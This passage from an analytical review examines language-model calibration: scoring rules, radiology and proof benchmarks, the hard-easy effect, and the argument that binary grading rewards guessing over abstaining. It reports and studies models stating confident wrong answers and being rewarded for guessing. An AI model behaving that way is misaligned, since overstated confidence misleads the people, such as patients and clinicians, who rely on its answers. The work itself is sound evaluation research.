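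The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. At confidence c, it gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so higher is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −2.3, one at 99% scores −4.6, and one at 100% scores minus infinity. This is the pre-training penalty with its sign reversed, applied to whether the answer is right instead of to the next token. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* used rewards based on this rule to train a model that drafts radiology reports, so that overstating its confidence would lower its expected reward.

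A rule can look fair without being proper. Suppose a right answer earns c points and a wrong one loses c points. The expected score is

p · c − (1 − p) · c = c(2p − 1)

If p, the chance of being right, is above one half, the expected score grows with the stated confidence c, so the best choice is to claim 100%. A model should claim certainty whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%. If p is below one half, the best choice is to claim 0%. The rule treats gains and losses alike, but it gives the model no reason to state a number in between.

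### RadLE 2.0

That weakness may affect RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model diagnoses 200 cases and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, or it can reply "I don't know". A right diagnosis at high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong one at the same confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000.

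An answer at full confidence therefore has an expected score of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, where p is the chance of being right. This is positive when p is above one half, so a model that maximizes its expected score would never reply "I don't know" to a case it had a 51% chance of diagnosing correctly. That threshold is low for medicine, where a confident misdiagnosis may do much more harm than a referral to a specialist. In general, if a right answer gains G points and a wrong one loses L, answering has a positive expected score when p is above L / (G + L), so a larger penalty for errors would raise the threshold.

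Whether full confidence also scores better than medium confidence depends on the points for the middle levels, which The Decoder does not give. If a medium answer earned or lost 5 points, its expected score would be 10p − 5, half the 20p − 10 of a full-confidence answer. Full confidence would then score best whenever p was above one half, and the rule would be improper in the way just described. If a medium answer instead earned 6 points and lost only 2, its expected score would be 8p − 2. "I don't know" would then be best when p was below 25%, medium confidence between 25% and about 67%, and full confidence above that. A rule that adds or deducts the same number of points at full confidence can thus still reward accurate confidence, provided the middle levels lose less relative to what they earn.

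A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points on the test, and the highest-scoring of the sixteen models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had answered fewer cases. Open-weight models and those built for medicine did especially badly because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence.

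On the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), in 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed just over half the cases correctly, ahead of radiology trainees at 45% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

Models differed clearly in how well they handed over uncertain cases, so the results The Decoder reports are more mixed than its conclusion that models still lack any sense of their own limits. The total score can't show whether a model knows its limits, because it combines accuracy, confidence and willingness to answer. A model could score about 760 points by getting 138 cases right and 62 wrong at full confidence, or by getting 76 right and replying "I don't know" to the other 124. The first model would be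 overconfident by 31 percentage points if full confidence means certainty, while the second would never be wrong. To tell them apart, a reader needs the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.

The option to abstain probably makes the models look more cautious than they are in ordinary use, since a patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot is unlikely to offer that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested medical question answering and found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. An explicit option to abstain helped consistently, and far more than using a larger model did.

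RadLE's cases are difficult, but its design does not separate cases that resemble published ones from cases that do not. Its results are therefore evidence about overconfidence in hard diagnoses, and they do not show whether novelty adds to it.

### A test of the third premise

To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, a tester can sort questions into four groups: familiar and easy, novel and easy, familiar and hard, and novel and hard. The groups have to be matched, and the two ways of matching them measure different things.

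One way is to match questions by their difficulty for people, as with the altered variants. This shows the whole effect of novelty, including any loss of accuracy, and suits the second premise. But if accuracy falls more than confidence on the variants, overconfidence will grow, as it might on any harder question. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested their trained model on two mathematics sets. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from the easier set to the harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

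The other way is to match questions by the model's own accuracy. GPT-4 got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, so the tester would pair them with ordinary problems, perhaps long multiplications, that it also solves about 39% of the time. Both groups are then equally hard for the model, so if its average confidence is higher on the novel questions, difficulty can't explain the greater overconfidence.

The table shows two possible outcomes with invented figures, in percent for accuracy and confidence and in points for overconfidence.

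| Group | Accuracy | Confidence if only difficulty matters | Overconfidence | Confidence if novelty adds to it | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 90 | 85 | −5 | 85 | −5 |
| Novel, easy | 90 | 85 | −5 | 93 | +3 |
| Familiar, hard | 50 | 65 | +15 | 65 | +15 |
| Novel, hard | 50 | 65 | +15 | 73 | +23 |

In both outcomes the model is overconfident on hard novel questions, so only a comparison with hard familiar questions can tell the outcomes apart. The easy groups matter too, because novelty might have an effect only when questions are hard, or might make a model more cautious when they are easy. Michael and colleagues varied only difficulty in LifeEval, a set of questions about life expectancy, so LifeEval supplies half of this design.

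Matching groups by accuracy can bias the comparison if the same answers are then used to measure overconfidence. Suppose a tester runs the model once on 1,000 questions and keeps a novel group and a familiar group that each scored 50%. Some questions will have entered a group through luck. If the novel questions were harder to begin with, the selected ones will include more lucky successes, and their true accuracy will be below 50%. The tester can avoid this bias by using one batch of runs for matching and a fresh batch for measuring overconfidence.

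The tester also has to decide in advance which kind of confidence to compare and how to treat abstentions. If a model declines half the novel questions and the tester drops them, the remaining questions are probably the ones it found easier. Reporting each group's abstention rate alongside its overconfidence at least makes this visible.

### Why ten problems are too few

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is

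SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy on ten questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 10) ≈ 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. Five correct answers out of ten are therefore compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. This uncertainty also affects overconfidence, because accuracy is one of the two terms used to calculate it. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 400.

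Small samples also inflate the ECE, because it averages absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a model gives 50% to each of ten problems and has exactly that chance of solving each, it will solve exactly five only about a quarter of the time. Over repeated tests, its average ECE would be 12 points, although its true calibration error is zero.

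Comparing two groups requires even more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in overconfidence near 50% accuracy, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a tester needs about 390 questions in each group. For a 20-point difference, about 100 per group are enough. First Proof's ten problems can show that a model gives wrong proofs without any sign of doubt, but they are too few to tell whether it is overconfident by 5 points or by 25. Running the same ten problems fifty times would measure the model's success rate on each of them more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model does on other problems.

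### Confidence in parts of a long answer

A radiology report or a proof contains many statements, some of which may be right when others are wrong. A single confidence score for the whole text can signal possible errors but not show where they are. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* tried scoring whole reports and also scoring each sentence, so that clinicians could review only the doubtful sentences. It found that the whole-report scores agreed well with clinicians' judgement.

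A proof's conclusion usually needs every step to be correct. Suppose a proof has 30 necessary steps and the model gives each a 98% chance of being correct. If errors were independent, the chance that the whole proof is correct would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. But errors often share a cause, such as one misread definition. The chance would be 98% if all possible errors always occurred together, and 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 40% if no two ever did. Since the step confidences are consistent with anything from 40% to 98%, a tester should separately ask the model for its confidence in the whole proof. An answer above 98% would be inconsistent, because a proof can't be more certain than its least certain necessary step.

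A model can be well calibrated on individual steps without being able to tell which proofs are wrong. Suppose it writes ten proofs of 50 steps each, and five of them contain one fatal error each. Then 495 of the 500 steps, or 99%, are correct. If the model assigns 99% confidence to every step, its step-level ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no indication of which five proofs are wrong. The step-level AUROC of 0.5 reveals this problem. The tester also has to define a correct step, since the steps after a fatal error may follow validly from something false. If a step counts as correct when it follows from the earlier ones, a single error doesn't cause all the later steps to be marked wrong.

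Steps in the same proof tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 steps carry less information than 500 independent observations. A common correction divides the total number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of steps per proof and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the 500 steps carry about as much information as 46 independent ones.

### Forecasting a verdict that graders may dispute

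A tester can ask the model to forecast the experts' verdict on a whole proof before anyone grades it. The question should name the event exactly, for instance "What is the probability that a majority of three referees will accept this proof without major revisions?" The experts' comments can't influence a forecast recorded in advance. By contrast, OpenAI's staff changed their assessment of the company's First Proof answers after reading other people's analysis.

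A good forecast should reflect how much experts disagree, which a majority verdict leaves out. Five of seven mathematicians accepted Aletheia's proof of First Proof's problem 8. If a forecast is scored against each of the seven verdicts and the scores are averaged, the best Brier score is 0.20, for a forecast of 71%, the share who accepted. A forecast of 95% scores 0.26. If only the majority verdict were used, the proof would count as correct, and the 95% forecast would score better than the 71% forecast.

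Disagreement can be much greater than that. *RadMatch* (2026), a method that compares radiology reports finding by finding, reports a rank correlation of only 0.40 between experts assessing the significant errors in CT reports. A correlation of 1 means that two graders put all the reports in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Seven AI judges had correlations of between 0.40 and 0.48 with the experts, and GPT-6 Astra was not clearly better than a much smaller open model. Most of the same judges reached about 0.8 on one set of chest X-ray reports, so the low figures for CT may reflect unsettled expert judgement more than weak AI judges. Where experts disagree this much, a model's measured calibration depends heavily on who graded it.

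The choice of passing mark causes a similar difficulty in proof grading. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares AI graders with human experts on competition-level proofs. In two of its three collections, the experts had graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The paper counts only a 7 as correct, but also reports results with both 6 and 7 counted as correct. Lowering the passing mark raises measured accuracy and so lowers measured overconfidence, even though the proofs and the confidence in them stay the same.

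The AI graders' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. This measure averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. One strict prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject correct proofs. In other cases, a grader repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing justification itself instead of marking the gap.

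Grading errors distort calibration in a predictable direction. Suppose a grader judges 88% of correct proofs and 88% of flawed proofs rightly. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy is

0.88p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.12 + 0.76p

A noisy grader can turn a true accuracy of 90% into a measured 80%, and a true 10% into 20%. A perfectly calibrated model would then look overconfident by 10 points on easy problems and underconfident by 10 on hard ones. This is the reverse of the hard-easy effect, so grading errors can hide that effect when it is real. The distortion is worse when graders mainly err by accepting flawed proofs, as the smaller models did in the study by Naik and colleagues. Such graders would raise measured accuracy most where most proofs are wrong, which is also where overconfidence is likely to be greatest. A tester with expert grades for part of the sample can estimate how often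 the grader accepts flawed proofs and rejects correct ones, then adjust for both.

Formal proof removes most of this noise. Once a proof is in Lean, a program accepts or rejects it, always with the same result. A tester could ask the model for its confidence in an ordinary written proof, have the proof translated into Lean, and use the program's verdict as z. But the translation can fail even when the written proof is correct. Naik and colleagues note that the breadth and ambiguity of proofs in ordinary language still make automatic translation difficult. Counting every failed translation as an error would make the model look overconfident, while dropping the failures would leave mostly correct proofs and make the model look better than it is.

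A program also checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Aletheia misread some Erdős problems and gave valid answers to the misread versions, which would have passed if translated as written. The tester therefore needs one forecast that the proof is valid and another that it settles the intended question. If the proof is in Lean, software can score the first forecast, but scoring the second still takes a person who knows what question was intended.

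## Whether overconfidence follows novelty or difficulty

Taken strictly, the third premise means that a model's confidence stays the same when its accuracy falls. Most experiments support a weaker version, in which confidence also falls, but by less than accuracy does. That result leaves open whether novelty causes the overconfidence, since a model may be overconfident on new questions only because they are hard for it.

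### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them little room to pick favourable results. Across 11 models, they found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%, but the gap varied widely between sets of questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, most models were right more than 95% of the time and slightly underconfident. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, average accuracy was 59% and many models were badly overconfident. Psychologists described this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people in the 1970s.

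The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | LSAT accuracy | LSAT confidence | SciQ accuracy | SciQ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 86 | 97 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 | 71 | 97 | 92 |
| o3 | 97 | 82 | 98 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 98 | 98 | 95 |

All five models answered the same 86 logic puzzles, but only the three that got most of them wrong were severely overconfident. Llama was overconfident by 55 points, while o3 was underconfident by 15. The puzzles had been in a public dataset since 2021, so they were probably not new to any of these models. Severe overconfidence therefore doesn't require novelty.

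However, accuracy alone doesn't determine confidence. For another set, the team supplied the answers, about half of them false. The team told each model that the answers were its own and asked how likely each one was to be right. Every model's accuracy was therefore 52%, but average confidence was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect mainly by regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's accuracy and confidence both average 70%, and that its confidence moves half as far as its accuracy. Its confidence is then 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time, which is 10 points too low, and 60% on questions it gets right 50% of the time, which is 10 points too high. Any set of questions with low enough accuracy will therefore produce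 overconfidence, whatever its content. To show an effect of novelty, a test has to find more overconfidence than low accuracy alone would produce.

### LifeEval

SciQ and the LSAT puzzles differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. LifeEval, which the same team built for the study, varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, but guessing within one year from sex alone is nearly hopeless. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability for every guess, so luck does not affect the scores.

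At the one-year radius, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At twenty years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the true probability, but only a little more than half as much.

These averages combine two groups that differed mainly in confidence. The five reasoning models and the six chat models guessed about equally well, with average true probabilities of 54.2% and 52.8%. But the average claimed probability was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models.

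Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, which they define as 1 minus the best achievable probability. The slope is 0 if a model's confidence matches the true probability, and 1 if the model guesses well but always states the same confidence, since each extra point of difficulty then adds a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so the strict third premise describes it almost exactly. The slope averaged 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

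Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. But it found almost none in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and that model was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18, so memory of the tables can't be the whole explanation. The hard-easy effect also remained when the team kept only responses without such evidence, although this left just 36 questions for o3.

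### Humanity's Last Exam

LifeEval questions all have the same simple form, whereas Humanity's Last Exam is closer to the tasks that the common account describes. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe its 2,500 questions, which nearly 1,000 specialists helped to write, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each question had to be original work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information, with an answer that a quick web search would not find.

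The paper's calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points. The figures were 8.5% and 73 points for DeepSeek-R1, 21.6% and 72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25.3% and 50 for GPT-5.

These figures probably exaggerate overconfidence, because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. A model that gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on those is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. Models not used in the filtering, such as GPT-5, should be less affected, but they may share many of the earlier models' errors.

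*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the exam with results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The last column below shows the calibration error on the exam with each stated confidence replaced by a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | Exam accuracy | Exam confidence | Exam calibration error | Error with random confidence |
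|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 100 | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 99 | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |

From GSM8K to the exam, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points but its confidence fell by only 7. o3's confidence fell more, by 29 points, while its accuracy fell by 76. But o3's calibration error on the exam was about the same as random confidence scores would produce, and Han and colleagues saw no clear relation between its confidence and its accuracy there. o3 improved on o1 partly because it stated lower confidence in general. This helped on the exam, where about four in five of its answers were wrong, but left it underconfident by 13 points on GSM8K. A small change to the prompt, asking o3 to explain its confidence score, raised its confidence on GSM8K from 84% to 90%.

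The exam's questions are newer and much harder than GSM8K's, so neither analysis can show whether novelty or difficulty caused the overconfidence. The most recent model in either analysis is GPT-5, from 2025. Two studies of models from 2026 used other kinds of questions.

### Recall and reasoning

Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that both were worse calibrated on logic puzzles than on trivia. Claude's calibration error on the puzzles grew after it answered. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning can sometimes create false certainty.

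This fits the common account, but the study does not report accuracy for each type of question. If the models got far more puzzles wrong, we would expect larger errors in their confidence on puzzles from the hard-easy effect alone. Kale also limited each output to 450 tokens (a few hundred words), which may be too few for a long puzzle. An answer cut off before its conclusion would count as wrong, and a model estimating its chances beforehand would not have allowed for the cutoff.

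Two annotators also sorted 200 of the wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before solving and 76% after, and failures of reasoning had the lowest. So models may be more confident in false recall than in bad reasoning. But the annotators included invented facts in that category only if the model stated them confidently, and they put answers that hedged between alternatives in another, so part of the difference follows from the definitions.

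Recall questions can also produce very poor calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five benchmarks. Calibration was poor on some of these, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One question asks when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a particular work from Richard Serra. The answer is 1969, but a model inferred from the two men's careers that 1961 was most plausible and gave this 75% confidence. Across the benchmarks, each model's calibration error was larger where its accuracy was lower. The correlation between the two was close to −1 for three of the models and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Low accuracy predicted poor calibration better than the need for reasoning did.

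### Incomplete lists

A model can also be overconfident that its answer is complete. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MuSoBench, a benchmark in which a model has to list every solution to a problem. In one task, the model looks for all the groups of numbers in a list that add up to a target. With the numbers 1 to 6 and a target of 7, there are four: 1 + 6, 2 + 5, 3 + 4 and 1 + 2 + 4. A model that lists only the three pairs has 100% precision, because all three are correct, but 75% recall, because it found three of the four solutions.

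Guan and colleagues compared each model's confidence with its recall. Models that reasoned briefly tended to list a few solutions and report high confidence. On a timetabling task, their calibration error exceeded 78 points in every model family. Adding a remark that there might be other solutions raised both recall and precision, so the models were able to find some of the solutions they had missed.

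These errors depend partly on what the models took "confidence" to mean. On the number task, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had 21% recall, 86% precision and a calibration error of 68 points when it reasoned at length. If its confidence was always above its recall, its average confidence was about 90%, close to its precision, so it may have been rating the solutions it listed rather than the completeness of the list. On the timetable task, it had 10% recall and 55% precision, and its average confidence, calculated the same way, was about 87%, which is too high under either interpretation.

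Software generated the problems, so most were probably new to the models, but the methods for solving them are standard. Guan and colleagues varied the complexity of the problems but did not include a set of familiar ones for comparison.

### Questions whose answers nobody published

The evidence against the third premise is strongest on questions that a model plainly cannot answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It classes fifty of these as unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Strong models typically gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

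Across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would score by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it too was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

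This is good evidence that confidence can fall when an answer is missing from a model's training, but the setting made the gap easy to recognize. The wording of a question about a kiosk on a given day makes it clear that hardly anyone could know the answer. The prompt also defined 25 as guessing. A base-9 sum has no such cue, because the familiar procedure still produces a plausible answer.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found the opposite with questions that look more ordinary. They asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from survey and other data, choosing figures that did not appear in that form in published sources. With each estimate, the models gave a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to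 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models were clearly overconfident about these new figures. But Hobor and colleagues did not ask them for comparable published statistics, and the models might have given ranges just as narrow for those. Stating a range is also a different task from choosing among four options, which may explain some of the contrast with the kiosk questions.

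### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, and models that reasoned at length were less overconfident on MuSoBench. Neither result isolates the effect of longer reasoning, because most comparisons are between different models, such as GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Experiments that change how long a single model reasons have given conflicting results.

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On average across the benchmarks, calibration improved with more effort, although the paper's abstract states that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from the lowest to the highest effort and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more, as the models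 became more confident in their wrong answers. One plausible reason is that reasoning can solve a physics problem, but when a question asks for a date the model never learned, it can produce arguments for a guess without supplying the date.

In other results, more reasoning effort had a small effect or none. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, it made the ranges wider but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of effort, and its Brier scores were 0.141 at the lowest, 0.117 at the middle and 0.121 at the highest. The improvement from the lowest level to the middle one was somewhat larger than the variation between runs, but the highest level brought no further gain. Brier scores also reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Hobor and colleagues cite an experiment by Lacombe and others in which larger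 reasoning budgets did increase overconfidence.

Some of the evidence is too weak to support either side. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a moderate amount of reasoning can make calibration worse. Their evidence on reasoning length comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 47 trick questions. Across the whole study, only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. They note that an uncertain model may be more likely to give an unusable response, which would bias the results towards overconfidence.

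Their figures also conflict. With the most reasoning, they report an ECE of 1.5 points, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24.5 points. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across all bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap on the same answers. The overall gap roughly halved, from 49 points without reasoning to 25 with the most, which suggests that longer reasoning helped.

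The better-designed studies fit the hard-easy effect. Longer reasoning improves calibration mainly where it also improves accuracy, because the model's confidence was already high.

### Attempts to separate novelty from difficulty

A direct test would compare a model's confidence on new and familiar questions that it gets right equally often. The Alice in Wonderland experiments varied familiarity among very easy questions, but the team did not collect probabilities.

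Mei and colleagues found that the models they tested were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (2018) and MMLU (2020) but much worse calibrated on StrategyQA (2021), GPQA (2023) and SimpleQA (2024). The older questions have had longer to spread into training data, so familiarity could explain the gap. But researchers often publish a new benchmark because models have mastered an old one, so newer benchmarks also tend to be harder. Mei and colleagues think the difference in accuracy explains the gap.

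Kale came closer by testing the same models in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi changed the calibration error by at most about 5 points. Three native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported before the models' training cut-offs, such as which city a regional politician was touring in 2023. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for these questions and the English ones.

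| Model | English trivia, before | Local questions, before | English trivia, after | Local questions, after | English logic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 42.1 | 19.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 37.8 | 7.7 | 25.5 | 47.2 |

Both models were much worse calibrated on local facts than on ordinary trivia, and the language can't be the main reason. Some of these facts may have been missing from their training data, which would make the questions new. But Kale notes that the two sets differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to local content alone. The models probably also got more of the local questions wrong. GPT-5.4's calibration error after answering was almost the same on local facts as on English logic puzzles, and Claude's was much smaller on local facts. This fits with difficulty mattering more than unfamiliarity, but it isn't proof without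 the accuracy figures.

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from image recognition. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into broad categories, then tested them on types within those categories that were missing from training. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the BREEDS benchmark, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the unseen types than on the seen ones, but confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. On a fourth dataset, of plant and animal species, both drops were smaller.

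The team then damaged pictures of familiar types, for example by blurring them, until a network lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen types. The damage lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average, while the unseen types lowered it by 9.9. On ImageNet, where both changes lowered accuracy by about 30 points, overconfidence grew by roughly 12 points with damaged pictures and 20 with unseen types. Lost accuracy therefore caused much of the overconfidence, but unseen types caused more than damage did.

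Even this comparison does not fully separate novelty from difficulty, because damaged pictures also differ visibly from the training pictures. A fairer control might use undamaged pictures of familiar types that the network often gets wrong.

The result is an analogy for language models rather than evidence about them. The networks in the main experiments were trained from random weights only to classify images, and their confidence is the probability they assign to a category. Starting with a network already trained on a larger set of images reduced overconfidence on unseen types but did not eliminate it. Language models learn from far more varied material and can reason about a question before stating a probability.

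None of the language-model studies above matched new and familiar questions by accuracy. Such a test could start by pairing Kale's local questions with well-known facts that the same models get wrong equally often.

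## How training affects confidence on unfamiliar tasks

The hard-easy effect describes when models are overconfident, but it does not explain why their confidence is so high to begin with. One explanation is that training and testing reward a model for answering and give it little reason to express doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, makes this argument in detail.

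"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a small trial with DeepSeek-V3 as its first example. The model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The variation shows that the model had no settled answer, yet each reply was a plain date with no sign of doubt.

### Errors that begin in pre-training

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that after pre-training, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, which uses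 the fact that when many items appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all.

Pre-training also tends to make a model's probabilities calibrated, at least in a weak sense. If a model gave too much probability to some class of outputs, scaling that probability down would reduce the training penalty, so training pushes it down. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. These are token probabilities, so the plots don't show what confidence GPT-4 would have stated if asked.

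The theory explains less about errors on new reasoning tasks, such as adding in base 9, because the answers follow a rule, unlike birthdays. Kalai and colleagues name two other sources of error that could apply to these tasks: a model poorly suited to the task and a prompt unlike the training text. They illustrate the first with letter counting. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues discuss unusual prompts only briefly and do not estimate how many errors they cause.

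### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so on average guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, but gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer who compares only the scores will prefer the second model.

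Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (although the paper lists it as 2) and 9 points for 90%. With the 3-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious one would still score 60. At a threshold of 25%, the penalty is a third of a point and the models tie, because each guess has exactly a 25% chance of being right.

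Stating the threshold in the instructions lets a single model adjust its caution to the penalty, so it can do well at every threshold. Without that information, a model that often abstains will do best under a harsh penalty and badly under a mild one. Kalai and colleagues also want established tests to adopt the rule, since a separate test for false statements would have little influence while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

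The argument has two gaps. First, the work does not include an experiment in which developers changed the grading and models became more cautious. Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical" in a talk named after the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Second, the argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct guess earns one point whether the model states 30% or 95% confidence. Since the grading rewards neither honest nor inflated confidence, something else would have to push the stated number up.

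Human ratings may be one cause of overconfidence. If the raters like an assured tone, the model that predicts their judgements will learn that preference and pass it on to the language model. The GPT-4 plots don't show whether this happened, because they compare the model only before and after the whole post-training process.

### Putting confidence into the reward

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate confidence during training. Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues at MIT developed a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward, which, with z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

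R = z − (q − z)²

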